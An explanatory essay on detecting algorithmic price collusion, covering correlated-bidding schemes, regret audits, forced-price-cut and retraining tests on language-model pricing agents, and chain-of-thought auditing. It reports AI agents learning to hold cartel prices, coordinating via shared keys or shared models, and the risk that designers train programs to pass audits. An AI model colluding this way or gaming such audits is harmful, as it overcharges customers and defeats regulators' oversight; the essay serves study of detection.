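In these examples, the harm at least shows up in average prices. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, a July 2026 preprint by Xu, Wu and colleagues, describes a way for bidders to take money from a seller without changing the overall pattern of any bidder's bids.

For example, two bidders compete for an item in a daily auction. The higher bidder wins and pays the seller the amount they bid. Each bidder offers $40 on half the days and $60 on the other half.

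| How the two bids are related | Each bidder's own record | Average winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | half $40, half $60 | $55 |
| Always the same | half $40, half $60 | $50 |
| Always opposite | half $40, half $60 | $60 |

If the bids are unrelated, the seller gets $60 on three days out of four. If the bidders always bid alike, the seller gets $60 only half the time, which averages $5 a day less. Taking turns bidding high, which is how people often imagine collusion, would help this seller. An auditor who looks at only one bidder's record sees the same mixture of $40 and $60 bids in every case.

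In the preprint's model, each bid has a part that can be explained by public information, such as the size of the order, and an unexplained part. The unexplained parts are unrelated across honest bidders but move together across colluding ones, although each bidder's own bids look exactly the same either way. A test that uses only one bidder's history and wrongly accuses 5% of honest bidders will therefore catch only 5% of colluding bidders, however long the history is. Xu and colleagues argue that a regret audit, which checks whether a bidder would have earned more by systematically replacing its own bids, would also miss the scheme if honest bids are noisy enough.

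The bidders can coordinate without exchanging messages during the auction. They could use a shared secret key to turn the public details of each round into the same random-looking number, then use that number to decide whether to bid high or low. Two agents built on the same model might not even need a key, because they may respond to the same information in similar ways. The companies using them may not know this.

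The result holds only if the shared signal is new in every round. If it stays high for several rounds in a row, each bidder's record will show streaks that an auditor can find. The scheme also isn't always profitable, because bidders who offer less win less often. It was profitable in every tested case where the outside bidders' offers also varied unpredictably, but two colluding bidders lost almost half their profit against an outsider that always made the same high bid.

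The evidence about Q-learning programs and German petrol stations still holds despite this blind spot, because prices did rise there. The blind spot concerns an additional kind of harm, and the same arithmetic applies to shops. If two shops each charge $40 or $60 at random and customers buy from the cheaper one, customers pay $45 on average when the prices are unrelated and $50 when they always match. A screen based on either shop's average price will show $50 in both cases.

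To find out whether language models bid alike, Xu and colleagues put 20 models from 19 developers in a simulated auction. They gave each model three sets of instructions, which made 60 agents, and had every agent bid on the same orders for 200 rounds. They repeated this at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They then removed the part of each bid that six features of the order could explain and measured how closely the agents' remainders moved together, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched.

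At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation was 0.053 between agents built on the same model (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) and 0.0001 between agents built on different models. These figures depend heavily on which features are accounted for. When only two were, the same-model correlation was about twice as high, at 0.110, so an auditor who knows little about the orders will see coordination where agents are only reacting to the same facts.

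This effect is small and the evidence for it is thin. In the strictest analysis, the interval excluded zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3. The figure also varied among developers, from 0.17 to −0.05, and several of the models were small and about two years old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The correlation tended to fall as temperature rose, and Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a higher setting. But the bids also became more scattered, which a company that wants good bids may not accept.

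### Comparing bidders with each other

An auditor who compares the two records from the small auction will soon notice that the bids always match. Comparing pairs of bidders is an established way to look for cartels, and it works well in the preprint's simulations. A pairwise test has about an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22 with 200 rounds of data, or 0.022 with 20,000 rounds.

In real markets, the bids of honest bidders can also move together. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of auctions on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid for the right to have their block added next, which a proposer sells to the highest bidder. The data cover 77,684 bids from 39 builders.

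Some operators ran several builders under different names, which is lawful and common there. After the researchers removed the pairs they could trace to one operator, 5% of the remaining pairs still had correlations above 0.81. They then removed pairs that submitted bids at almost the same moment, which they assumed shared equipment, and the 5% cutoff fell to 0.50. To wrongly flag no more than 5% of honest pairs, a screen would have to ignore any correlation below 0.50.

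Collecting more data does not solve the problem. The researchers increased the number of rounds from 100 to 3,000 for 55 pairs with long records. Chance correlations almost disappeared, but the level that 5% of real pairs exceeded fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. Colluding bidders can therefore stay just below the threshold indefinitely. The researchers estimate that at a correlation of 0.50, five colluding builders could take 4.6% of the proposers' revenue, while two could take only about 0.5%.

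The language-model experiment and the Ethereum data do not fit together well. Builders do not run language models, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and the correlation among same-model agents was about a tenth of the lowest threshold, so a screen would miss them. But the revenue estimates are based on correlations of 0.50 or more, so they are little help in judging how much these agents would cost a seller. No one has confirmed that the remaining Ethereum pairs are honest, either. If some of them were colluding, the researchers have set the threshold too high.

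Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop trying to distinguish collusion from one operator lawfully using several bidding names in these data, and should count independent decision-makers instead. They measured concentration in a single day's leading bids with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the bidders' shares. With 40 bidding names counted separately, the index was 0.066, about the same as in a market with 15 equal bidders. Grouping the names into 23 known operators raised it to 0.228, which corresponds to between four and five equal bidders. Adding groups of names that bid alike raised it to 0.278.

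This is useful because an authority will treat a market differently if it thinks the market has 15 serious competitors rather than four. But the count depends on grouping the names correctly. The researchers could link only about half of the builders to a known operator. When they grouped names by bidding behavior alone, they split one operator's five names across groups and merged two operators that were listed separately.

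The method would also be poor at finding companies that share a language model. It groups bidders whose correlation is around 0.80 or higher, but the agents using the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, so it would classify them as independent. To find out how many companies use the same model, an authority would have to ask them, as Clark and Ershov propose for petrol stations.

### What authorities screen for

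The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says it already screens for algorithmic collusion. According to its March 2026 blog post *AI and collusion*, it uses machine learning and AI agents alongside older methods, and treats the results as one part of the evidence in a case. It also uses data analysis and AI to look for companies that secretly agree on who will win a public contract (bid rigging).

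The work draws on the CMA's Data, Technology and Insight directorate, where data scientists, engineers, behavioral scientists, digital forensics specialists and other staff work with the authority's economists and lawyers. The post does not give the size of the directorate, the markets it screens or the number of alarms so far, so outsiders cannot judge how well the screening works.

The CMA has other ways to find cartels. It offers informants up to £250,000, and its leniency policy now covers companies that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Both depend on somebody knowing about the arrangement, so to find collusion that algorithms have learned on their own, the CMA has to rely on its own screening or on complaints about prices.

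Larger authorities have a similar problem. Coglianese and Lai (2022) report in *Antitrust by Algorithm* that the US Federal Trade Commission has about 600 antitrust staff, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division about 750 and the European Commission's competition department about 850. They argue that hiring more people may no longer be enough, because software changes prices too often and too subtly for staff to follow without similar tools.

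No authority appears to have published a case in which a screen led it to collusion that algorithms had learned independently. The cases that officials and lawyers usually cite involve people who agreed on prices or competitors who used a common service. In 2016, for example, the CMA acted against two poster sellers on Amazon who had used software to carry out a price agreement, as sellers had in the 2015 US case. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance*, employees emailed each other to complain when the software malfunctioned.

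Fisher (2025) lists US lawsuits over rents, hotel rooms and health insurance payments in which competitors allegedly let a shared algorithm coordinate their prices. In every one, the plaintiffs allege a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors gave private data to the same pricing company and accepted its recommendations. Lawyers can prove such a case with contracts and data transfers, without showing what the algorithm had learned.

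## Auditing a seller's own pricing records

When two programs separately learn to charge high prices, lawyers have no contracts or data transfers to find, but each seller still has a record of what it charged and how much it sold. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that uses only these records. The regulator checks whether the seller could have earned more by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A competitive seller could have gained little, but a seller that keeps its price high alongside a rival gives up the profit it could have made by undercutting.

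The regulator does not need the source code or an explanation of the strategy, so it can run the audit even if the operator does not know what its program has learned.

### Regret and calibrated regret

Suppose each unit costs the seller c. If it charges p in period t, it earns:

profit_t(p) = (p − c) × sales_t(p)

Here sales_t(p) is the quantity it would have sold at that price, given what its rivals actually charged in that period. A replacement rule, σ, exchanges some prices for others, such as "1.66 whenever the price was 1.92". If the seller actually charged p_t, its regret against the rule is:

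regret(σ) = average over all periods of [profit_t(σ(p_t)) − profit_t(p_t)]

Calibrated regret, which computer scientists also call swap regret, is the highest regret against any replacement rule. The table shows calibrated regret for a seller in the two-seller game from the Q-learning experiment, where each unit costs 1 and both sellers charge the same price in every period.

| Both sellers charge | Profit per period | Best replacement | Profit at that price | Calibrated regret |
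|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | none | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.78 | 0.323 | about 1.62 | 0.355 | 0.032 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.338 | about 1.66 | 0.410 | 0.072 |

A regulator that tolerated regret of up to 0.05 would fail the sellers charging 1.92 but pass those charging 1.78, so the limit has to be quite strict.

A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues give an example that shows why this is not enough. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Under competition, the sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Instead, both charge 0.66, except that the first seller charges 0.30 to buyers it can recognize as valuing both products at 0.50 or less. The table shows what the first seller earns per buyer, and what it would have earned with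 other prices.

| First seller's prices | Profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to low-value buyers, 0.66 to the rest (actual) | 0.178 |
| About 0.52 to everyone (best single price) | 0.177 |
| 0.30 to low-value buyers, 0.60 to the rest | 0.191 |

No single price would have earned more than the seller's actual prices, because what the seller gains from its knowledge of low-value buyers offsets the profit it loses by not undercutting. Calibrated regret reveals that loss because a replacement rule can change the price of 0.66 while keeping the price of 0.30.

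Hartline, Wang and Zhang later proved, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), that the simpler measure can also fail when no seller has special knowledge. Many learning programs judge each price by its total past profit, so they adapt slowly when a rival changes strategy. A rival can exploit this to steer such a program into high prices that benefit both sellers, leaving both with little regret by the simpler measure.

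### Ignoring retaliation on purpose

The seller charging 1.92 can defend itself by arguing that its rival would have retaliated against a price cut. Even one period of retaliation would have cost the seller more than the cut gained, so 1.92 was the more profitable price. The audit excludes this defense by holding the rival's prices at their actual levels.

Hartline and colleagues deliberately treat a price as collusive if it makes sense only because of how rivals would react later. Fear of retaliation keeps collusive prices high, so if the regulator accepted that fear as a reason for not cutting the price, sellers facing the most effective threats would look the least collusive.

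The regulator also doesn't have to settle whether Q-learning programs really punish each other. A program that predicts punishment and one that relies on a single outdated estimate both give up the same profit, so both fail the audit.

But a shop would also fail the audit if it kept its price up because a rival's faster software would match any cut, and US courts do not treat that behavior alone as an offense. Judge Breyer doubted that a court could correct such pricing. That objection is weaker for software, because an operator can install a program that learns which prices sell best without planning around what rivals will do next.

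### From records to a verdict

The seller's records show how much it sold at a price of 1.92, but the regulator also needs to know how much it would have sold at 1.66. The seller therefore has to experiment with different prices. In each period, it records the probability its program gave to every possible price, the price the program then drew, and the quantity sold.

For example, suppose a program charges 1.66 in a random 2% of periods and sells to 62% of customers each time. The regulator records 31 (62% divided by 2%) for each of those periods and zero for the others. Over many periods, the average comes to 0.62, the share of customers who would have bought at 1.66. By doing this for every price, the regulator can estimate the profit from any replacement rule.

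The regulator may not know the seller's costs, so it sets a range of plausible costs and uses the one that makes the seller's regret smallest. It then adds an error margin to that regret, which is larger when the seller has experimented less. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level of regret.

The burden of proof is therefore on the seller, and an honest seller with poor records will fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues show that a seller can fix this by adding random prices to almost any good pricing program. If there are 15 possible prices and each must come up at least 1% of the time, the program has to choose at random in 15% of periods.

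Some sellers never use certain prices. A seller may always charge 2.99 instead of 3.00, or avoid the number 13. The original audit could not pass such a seller unless the seller changed its program. The 2025 version can, because it uses pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the records.

The audit relies on the fact that raising a price does not increase sales. If a shop has charged 2.99 but never 3.00, the regulator assumes that it would have sold as much at 3.00 as at 2.99. The shop then appears to have lost at most a cent per sale by not charging 3.00, which hardly affects the result. For a price lower than any the shop has charged, the regulator assumes that every customer would have bought. In the two-seller game, this assumption would not count against a seller that never charged less than 1.20, since selling to every customer at 1.19 would earn only 0.19, less than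 the competitive profit of 0.22.

A seller that charged the competitive price of 1.47 in every period would still not be safe, because it has no evidence to rule out that a slightly lower price would have attracted everyone. The new version therefore helps sellers that skip some prices, but they still have to experiment with others.

The audit can also help sellers that never recorded their programs' probabilities of choosing each price. If a program changes its behavior slowly, the regulator can estimate these probabilities from how often each price appeared over a period of time. Hartline and colleagues do not yet have a test for whether a program changes slowly enough.

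### How much data the audit needs

Both versions come with a number of periods that is enough for a reliable verdict:

periods = 2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × highest price ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, α is the acceptable chance of error, r is the target level of regret, and π is the lowest probability the program gives to any price it uses. A seller with regret of up to r will probably pass, and one with regret of 2r or more will probably fail. The result for sellers in between is uncertain. In the 2025 version, these guarantees apply to pessimistic regret.

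The regulator could set r at 0.015 to catch the sellers charging 1.78, whose regret is 0.032. With 15 prices, a highest price of about 2, a 5% chance of error and each price appearing at least 1% of the time, the formula gives about 740 billion periods, or seven million years at one price every five minutes.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and a regulator might learn enough from far fewer periods. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the number is large and recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent transactions. In their simulation of only a million periods, the estimated regret distinguished high prices from competitive ones when the auditor knew the seller's cost. But they compared that estimate with an example threshold without adding the error margin, which was so large that including it would have made every seller fail.

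### High prices that look like high costs

Not knowing the seller's costs is a different problem that more data will not solve. In the two-seller game, a price of 1.92 is far too high for a seller whose cost is 1, but it would be the best response to a rival charging 1.92 if the seller's cost were about 1.53. If the regulator considers costs up to 1.25 plausible, the seller's regret falls from 0.07 to 0.02. If it accepts costs up to 1.53, the regret falls to zero and the seller passes the audit.

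The simulation shows that this can happen without any deception. Two simple Q-learning programs had costs of 0.1 and 0.2, which their operators had entered correctly. In most runs, the programs settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. But at an assumed cost of 0.3, its estimated regret was only about 0.003, so an auditor who found that cost believable would have passed the seller.

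Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the market. They also suggest requiring pricing-software vendors to log the costs that sellers enter. In the simulation, such a log would have shown the true cost of 0.1 and exposed the high price. The log would not help against a seller that deliberately entered a false cost.

### High prices without threats

If every seller in a market has almost no calibrated regret, prices will be competitive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when only one of two sellers meets this standard. The proof that Quanta recounts comes from this paper.

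In the basic model, production costs nothing, customers buy from the cheaper seller, and nobody will pay more than 1. With 100 possible prices, competition would push the sellers' prices down to 0.02 or less. The first seller installs a learning program with low regret. The second draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution and ignores what the first charges, so it cannot threaten the first seller.

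Suppose the second seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. If the first seller charges p, it wins the customer with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average. These earnings are highest when p is 0.50, so the learning program settles there and earns 0.25 per period. A lower price would win more customers but earn less overall. The second seller earns 0.125, and customers pay 0.375 on average.

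The second seller can do better by choosing a different distribution. In the numerical results, the best distribution led to an average price of about 0.74 and a roughly equal split of the profit. The proofs guarantee a much smaller fraction of the monopoly price, but they also show that neither seller could gain much by switching to any other program. This goes against the common view in economics that high prices must come from either threats or a failure to maximize profit.

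The first seller would pass the audit, but Hartline and colleagues reply, correctly, that their audit would catch the second. In the simple case, if the first seller's price is held at 0.50, the second could have charged 0.49 every time and earned 0.49 instead of 0.125. In reality, the learning program would soon have responded with lower prices, but the audit ignores such reactions.

The audit works only if it covers both sellers. A regulator that checked only the seller with the more sophisticated software would find nothing wrong, and prices would stay high. Even with both sets of records, the regulator could not tell whether the other seller had planned the outcome. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that a seller that commits to high prices as a strategy looks the same as an ignorant one that charges too much. He calls both non-competitive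 and leaves open whether either is colluding.

### Should the law permit only programs that pass?

Hartline favors requiring sellers to use programs whose calibrated regret shrinks toward zero. Such programs already exist, and a seller can use one regardless of what its rivals do. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues also argue that a business has no good reason to use software that fails to maximize its profit, so banning such software would do little harm. They describe this as a per se rule, under which failing the audit would be illegal without any inquiry into the effects on customers. Deciding which costs are believable would still require examining each market more closely.

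But such a law would also punish incompetence. A shopkeeper who sets prices by hand and charges too much loses customers but commits no offense. If the shop's software set the same prices, the shop would be breaking the law. The harm to customers is a good reason to make the shop replace its software, but a much weaker reason to fine it as a member of a cartel.

The audit would also cause trouble by treating the seller's cost as fixed and counting only the current period's profit. A hotel may turn down a cheap booking on Monday because it expects a guest who will pay more for the room on Tuesday. This is sensible even if the hotel has no competitors, but it can show up as regret. Conversely, the audit would pass some harmful arrangements, including the coordinated bidding that Xu and colleagues describe.

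The requirement might also conflict with other rules. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* proves that, in some games, programs with no calibrated regret inevitably produce patterns of play that give the players useful information about each other. It concludes that recent California and New York laws, which it interprets as attempts to suppress such implicit communication, are incompatible with good learning. The proof covers specially constructed games, so it does not show how often the conflict would arise in ordinary markets.

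The audit also covers only what happened during the recorded period, so a program that passes may still be unsafe. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or a competitive one. If the competitive program runs, the seller passes, even if the regulator knows about the coin. A law based on the audit would therefore have to require sellers to keep passing it, rather than let a regulator approve a program once and for all.

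Online marketplaces would be the most practical place to start. Platforms such as Airbnb and eBay could check pricing tools before recommending them to sellers, and they have many transaction records. They would still need a test that works with much less data, which Hartline and colleagues list as an open problem. A petrol station that changes its price ten times a day, for example, produces fewer than 4,000 price records a year.

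## Testing a system by forcing a price cut or retraining it

A seller can fail the regret audit even if no rival has ever threatened it, because the audit excludes retaliation by design. To find out whether a threat exists, someone has to cut a price and watch what the rival does.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Hieu Tran and Hong Yu, October 2026) shows that prices and profits cannot establish how a seller would respond to a rival's price cut. Tran and Yu trained language models to set prices, then let copies of the same model compete. In two of the resulting markets, both sellers charge twice their cost in nearly every period and earn about one and a half times the competitive profit. A seller that cuts its price by 10% gains in one market because its rival does not respond. In the other, the rival matches the cut, and the seller earns less than if it had kept its price unchanged.

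An authority would want to treat these markets differently because better software should lower prices only if the sellers have not learned to collude, as Calvano and colleagues pointed out. Where the rival matches cuts, the authority would have to change how the sellers respond to each other. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) aims to detect and dismantle the punishment instead of targeting high prices directly.

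### Copying a market and changing one price

Tran and Yu copy everything in a running simulated market, including the price history and any notes the agents have written to themselves. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price for a single period, then let both versions continue. The original shows what the rival would have charged without the cut.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and one of them cuts its price to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut of 0.18, which is a response of 1 per unit of the cut. If it charges 1.72 in the copy instead, the response is 0.5.

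Language models' output is partly random, so two copies could give different answers by chance. Tran and Yu therefore give both copies the same random draws, so their answers should be identical until the price cut changes their inputs. As a check, they ran pairs of copies without any cut. The rival's answers agreed 94% to 98% of the time when the models ran on the researchers' own server, but only 23% to 45% of the time with OpenAI models reached over the internet, because OpenAI does not guarantee that the same draws will produce the same answer. This makes the results noisier but should not bias them.

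Competing sellers also follow price cuts, as Dorner pointed out about the earlier simulations. The test therefore compares the rival with a seller that maximizes its current profit. In this market, such a seller would charge about 1.62 against a price of 1.81 and about 1.54 against a price of 1.63, so it would follow the cut by about 0.08, or 0.4 for each unit of the cut. Tran and Yu call a response enforcement only if it is larger than this and the cut is unprofitable over the following periods. They do not examine what produces the response, and even a program that only copies its rival's last price can enforce a cartel.

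### Checks on the test

Tran and Yu checked whether the test would detect real punishment by trying it on agents they knew would punish. They told one language model to hold the monopoly price and to respond to any cut by charging the competitive price for one period. The model lowered its price by 1.72 for each unit of the forced cut, and the cut lost money.

The test did worse when the agents could not see each other clearly. In a second simulated market, agents traded an asset whose value only they knew, and random orders from uninformed traders partly hid what each agent did. Agents instructed to punish deviations could see only the total of all orders, and they often punished when nobody had deviated. When someone did deviate, the test could not distinguish their response from zero.

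The researchers also used placebos, which are agents that cannot collude or have no reason to. One was a trader with no competitor, and another was a seller rewarded only for its current profit. If a placebo behaves like the agent under investigation, the threat of later punishment cannot explain that behavior.

A further check multiplies every amount of money by ten. A competitive price of 1.47 becomes 14.70, and a cartel's price should rise in the same proportion. One trained model had learned to add 0.50 to its cost. At the original scale it charged 1.50, which looked like sensible competition. At the larger scale it charged 10.50, and its profit fell to about a tenth of the competitive level. The check can expose a fixed rule like this one, but an agent that passes may still be following some other rule.

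### What the sellers had learned

The table shows results for several kinds of seller, each paired with a seller of the same kind. For the trained models, the results are from the first training run.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Rival's response per unit of the cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Small model trained against its own copy | 0.10 | 0.00 | No |
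| Small model trained against a rival that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Small model trained against a rival that often undercuts it | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions only | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The small model is Qwen3-0.6B, which anyone can download. Tran and Yu trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely in future if it brought more profit. What it learned depended on its opponent. Against a copy of itself, it settled on the fixed markup of 0.50. That price is close to the competitive one, and cutting it loses money even if nobody responds.

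The model was trained against a rival that always copied its last price. Undercutting this rival raised the model's profit for only one period, so the model learned to keep its price high. But the rival never cut its price first, so the model never learned how to respond to a cut. When two copies of the model competed, either could have gained by undercutting the other. The result was the same in all three training runs.

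Another rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10% to 25% in about half the periods. Matching these cuts was immediately profitable, so the model learned to match them. It had learned only to maximize its profit against a rival that cheats, but when two copies of the model competed, each one's matching discouraged the other from cutting its price.

This happened in four of nine training runs, though only narrowly in two of them. In three others, prices were just as high but a 10% cut was profitable, and in the remaining two the copies often drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With so few runs, the true share of runs with this result could be between 14% and 79%. Even in the first run, where the copies did enforce high prices, a seller could gain by cutting its price by up to 5%, while a 20% cut clearly lost money, so an investigator who tried only one size of cut could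 reach the wrong conclusion.

The model could have stopped the cheating by starting a price war, and would have earned more that way than by matching. It tried this only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities per run. When the researchers replaced one answer in ten with a price war during training, the model learned to wage them in all four runs. Copies of these models still settled on prices about twice their cost. In one run, every cut the researchers tried lost money, and the operator would have seen nothing unusual in the prices.

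Most models given instructions but no further training followed fixed rules. Of nine such pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Multiplying the currency by ten changed how competitive six of seven groups of sellers appeared. Tran and Yu also found that a model told to care only about current profit tended to follow its rival's price. That tendency, which Fish and colleagues had used as evidence, therefore does not prove punishment.

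These results all come from simulated markets, and the pricing market had only two sellers. The trained models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and had about 100,000 periods of experience, compared with millions for the Q-learning programs. Larger models might find strategies that these did not. The test changes a price for just one period, so it would miss a rival that retaliates only after repeated cuts.

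### Is one forced cut enough?

Tran and Yu conclude that the Q-learning programs punish price cuts. But they used a cut lasting one period, as Calvano and colleagues had, so the objection that a better-planned deviation would be profitable still applies.

A price recovery after a forced cut does not by itself show that two programs were defending a high price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied pairs of Q-learning programs, whose tables fix what happens after every possible pair of prices once learning stops. In 914 of 1,024 trained pairs, all 225 starting points led back to the same prices or the same repeating cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Pairs of random tables also returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though more slowly.

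Researchers also matched each trained program with a scripted rival that used grim punishment: it started at a high price and, once undercut, stopped cooperating for good. Of 2,048 programs, 77% undercut this rival within four periods. The programs had apparently not learned to take threats into account in general.

They trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule to check whether their different training method explained why they had found such profitable deviations. The best deviation still raised profit by 10.4%, compared with 17.5% in the main study. Judging from these five pairs, the training method explains some of the difference.

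*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), by contrast, reports punishment in every run where the programs had reached an equilibrium, so the pattern does not come from averaging many runs. But in some simulations the punishment was too weak to deter the tested price cut, and further learning did not strengthen it. A forced cut can show that one particular deviation is unprofitable, but to learn whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high, an investigator has to look for more profitable ones.

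### Sellers that punish themselves

A test that watches only the rival's response can also miss why a price cut fails. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, trained Q-learning programs that could see only their own last price. Neither program could respond to the other's price cuts, yet over 100 simulations their prices and profits were closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

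When Courthoud forced one program to cut its price, the other kept charging the same amount. The program that had cut its price had learned to punish itself for doing so. It lowered its price even further and earned less for a few periods before returning to the high price.

After the program charged a low price, its table called for an even lower one, and the cost of going lower counted against every cut it tried. To discover that it could stay at the profitable lower price instead, it would have had to try that price twice in a row by chance. If one price in fifty is random, two random prices in a row come up about once in 2,500 periods, and both would have to be the profitable one.

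Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward sellers for keeping prices high and punish them for departing from those prices. Courthoud notes that self-punishment fits this definition but accepts that people may disagree about calling it collusion. In Tran and Yu's test, the rival's response would be zero. Whether or not this behavior counts as collusion, forbidding programs to look at rivals' prices would not have protected these customers.

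### Retraining one seller

Courthoud proposes a test that does not depend on which program does the punishing. One program relearns from scratch, starting with random prices, while the other keeps its old strategy. If prices were high, the retrained program finds a strategy that earns more by exploiting its rival. If the rival always charges the competitive price, the retrained program returns to that price and gains nothing. According to a short summary of *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, the new strategies are usually, but not always, more competitive.

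Courthoud treats a gain from retraining as evidence of collusion, but a cartel with an effective threat would show no gain. In Harrington's two-price game, a program retrained against grim punishment would return to the high price if it put enough weight on future profits. It would then gain nothing, just like a program in a competitive market. The test works on Q-learning programs because the strategies they learn usually have weaknesses. An investigator therefore has to consider the price as well, because a program that gains nothing at a high price may be facing an effective threat.

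Courthoud considers forced retraining infeasible in a real market. Like the original training, it could take years at real prices. The seller would lose money while its program tried bad prices, and every rival would have to stop learning until the test ended.

Courthoud therefore tried retraining on records from a single seller. For each price the program had tried in each situation, the records contain the profit it earned and the situation that followed. An investigator can treat the most recent entries as the rival's current behavior and calculate the best strategy from them without changing any real prices. In the simulations, this again produced more competitive prices when the sellers had been colluding and no improvement when the rival was competitive. But the results were noisier, and in the standard market the new strategy's profit was not significantly higher. Most of the experiments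 in such records date from early in training, so they may reflect a strategy that the rival has since abandoned.

### What a regulator would need

Computing power would not be the main obstacle. Tran and Yu's whole study took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors and $245 in OpenAI fees.

Getting a working copy would be harder. For a language-model agent, a working copy means the exact version of the model and its instructions, notes and price history at the time in question. If the model runs on a vendor's server, the vendor may already have replaced that version.

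*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* describes a test that needs no estimate of demand. An authority queries each seller's frozen program for the price it would charge after every possible pair of last prices, then maps where prices go from each pair. If the sellers punish price cuts, many routes pass through the same pair of low prices before returning to the high price. In 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, three measures of this kind each had a correlation with the collusion index of between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. But the measures miss grim punishment, because prices never return to the high price, and the number of queries grows as quickly with each added seller as the Q-learning tables did.

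A regulator also needs to choose the right rivals for the test. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen programs from different training runs, the index, measured by prices, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. A pair of programs that charged high prices in the real market could therefore look almost competitive if an investigator tested one of them against a stand-in. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also cite an experiment by Eschenbaum and co-authors in which programs that saw only their own last price kept prices high with new partners, so stand-ins may work for some designs. To tell whether a stand-in would work, the investigator would first need to know what the program observes.

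The simulated market also has to resemble the real one. The figure of 0.4 per unit for a seller that maximizes current profit depends on costs and on how customers react to prices, and a regulator would have to estimate both. Small details can also change the response. In one of Tran and Yu's training runs with forced price wars, the same 20% cut started a war in period 3 but only a matching cut in period 51, apparently because the model's input included the period number. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds signs of punishment under some price-updating arrangements but not others, so a simulation in which sellers always update prices at the same time could give the wrong answer about a market in which they take turns.

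If an authority cannot copy the market, it could try real price cuts. Tran and Yu suggest comparing the responses across matched markets. For example, the authority could arrange for one petrol station in each of 50 towns to cut its price by 2 cents on a random day, then compare nearby stations' reactions with price changes in 50 similar towns. This would avoid having to build a realistic simulation. But the towns would never be identical, so the authority would need many more tests than with exact copies.

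Finally, the authority needs legal power over every seller whose program it wants to test. Demanding a copy of a program is like demanding documents, although competitors would have to trust the authority with their software. Ordering a firm to change a price or retrain its program in a live market goes much further, because the authority would be interfering with the firm's business before proving any wrongdoing. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* treats the extent of access as a regulatory choice that has to weigh detection against confidentiality.

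Vendors of pricing software could run such tests most easily. A vendor can run its program against copies of itself before renting it to competing hotels, without needing anyone else's secrets. The vendor would learn less about how the program behaves against another vendor's product. It could also use the test to train a program that passes. Tran and Yu acknowledge this risk, noting that designers can learn from their audit what an auditor would look for.

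## Reading a model's reasoning and internal workings

A forced price cut shows how a program responds to one event, but not why. An auditor who wants to know why, or to find strategies that no test triggered, can try to examine the program's source code, training data, chain of thought (the reasoning a language model writes before it acts), and activations (the numbers a model computes between reading its input and producing its output).

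### Source code and training data

The source code of a Q-learning program shows an auditor what the program can observe, what it is designed to maximize and how it explores, all of which can affect prices. But the code doesn't contain the price the program will charge after a rival cuts its own. That price comes from the program's table, which training fills in, so the same code can produce a different strategy each time it runs.

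Reading a language model's code reveals even less. The code performs the same kinds of calculation whatever the model has learned. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a mid-sized model may have 70 billion of them.

Training data can at least suggest what to look for. An auditor who knew that Tran and Yu's small model was trained against a rival that often undercut it would have known to test whether the model matched price cuts. But that training did not lead to the same strategy in every run.

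Developers have this difficulty with their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched one model's training for the source of its tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, but found no definitive root cause.

### Comparing stated reasons with actual causes

A chain of thought seems the easiest thing to audit because it is in plain language. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether reading it would reveal collusion. Nine language models set prices in the two-seller market from the Q-learning experiment, and eight of them also did so in a three-seller version. Each model competed against copies of itself for 300 rounds. In every round it saw the most recent prices and its own total profit, reasoned step by step and chose a price.

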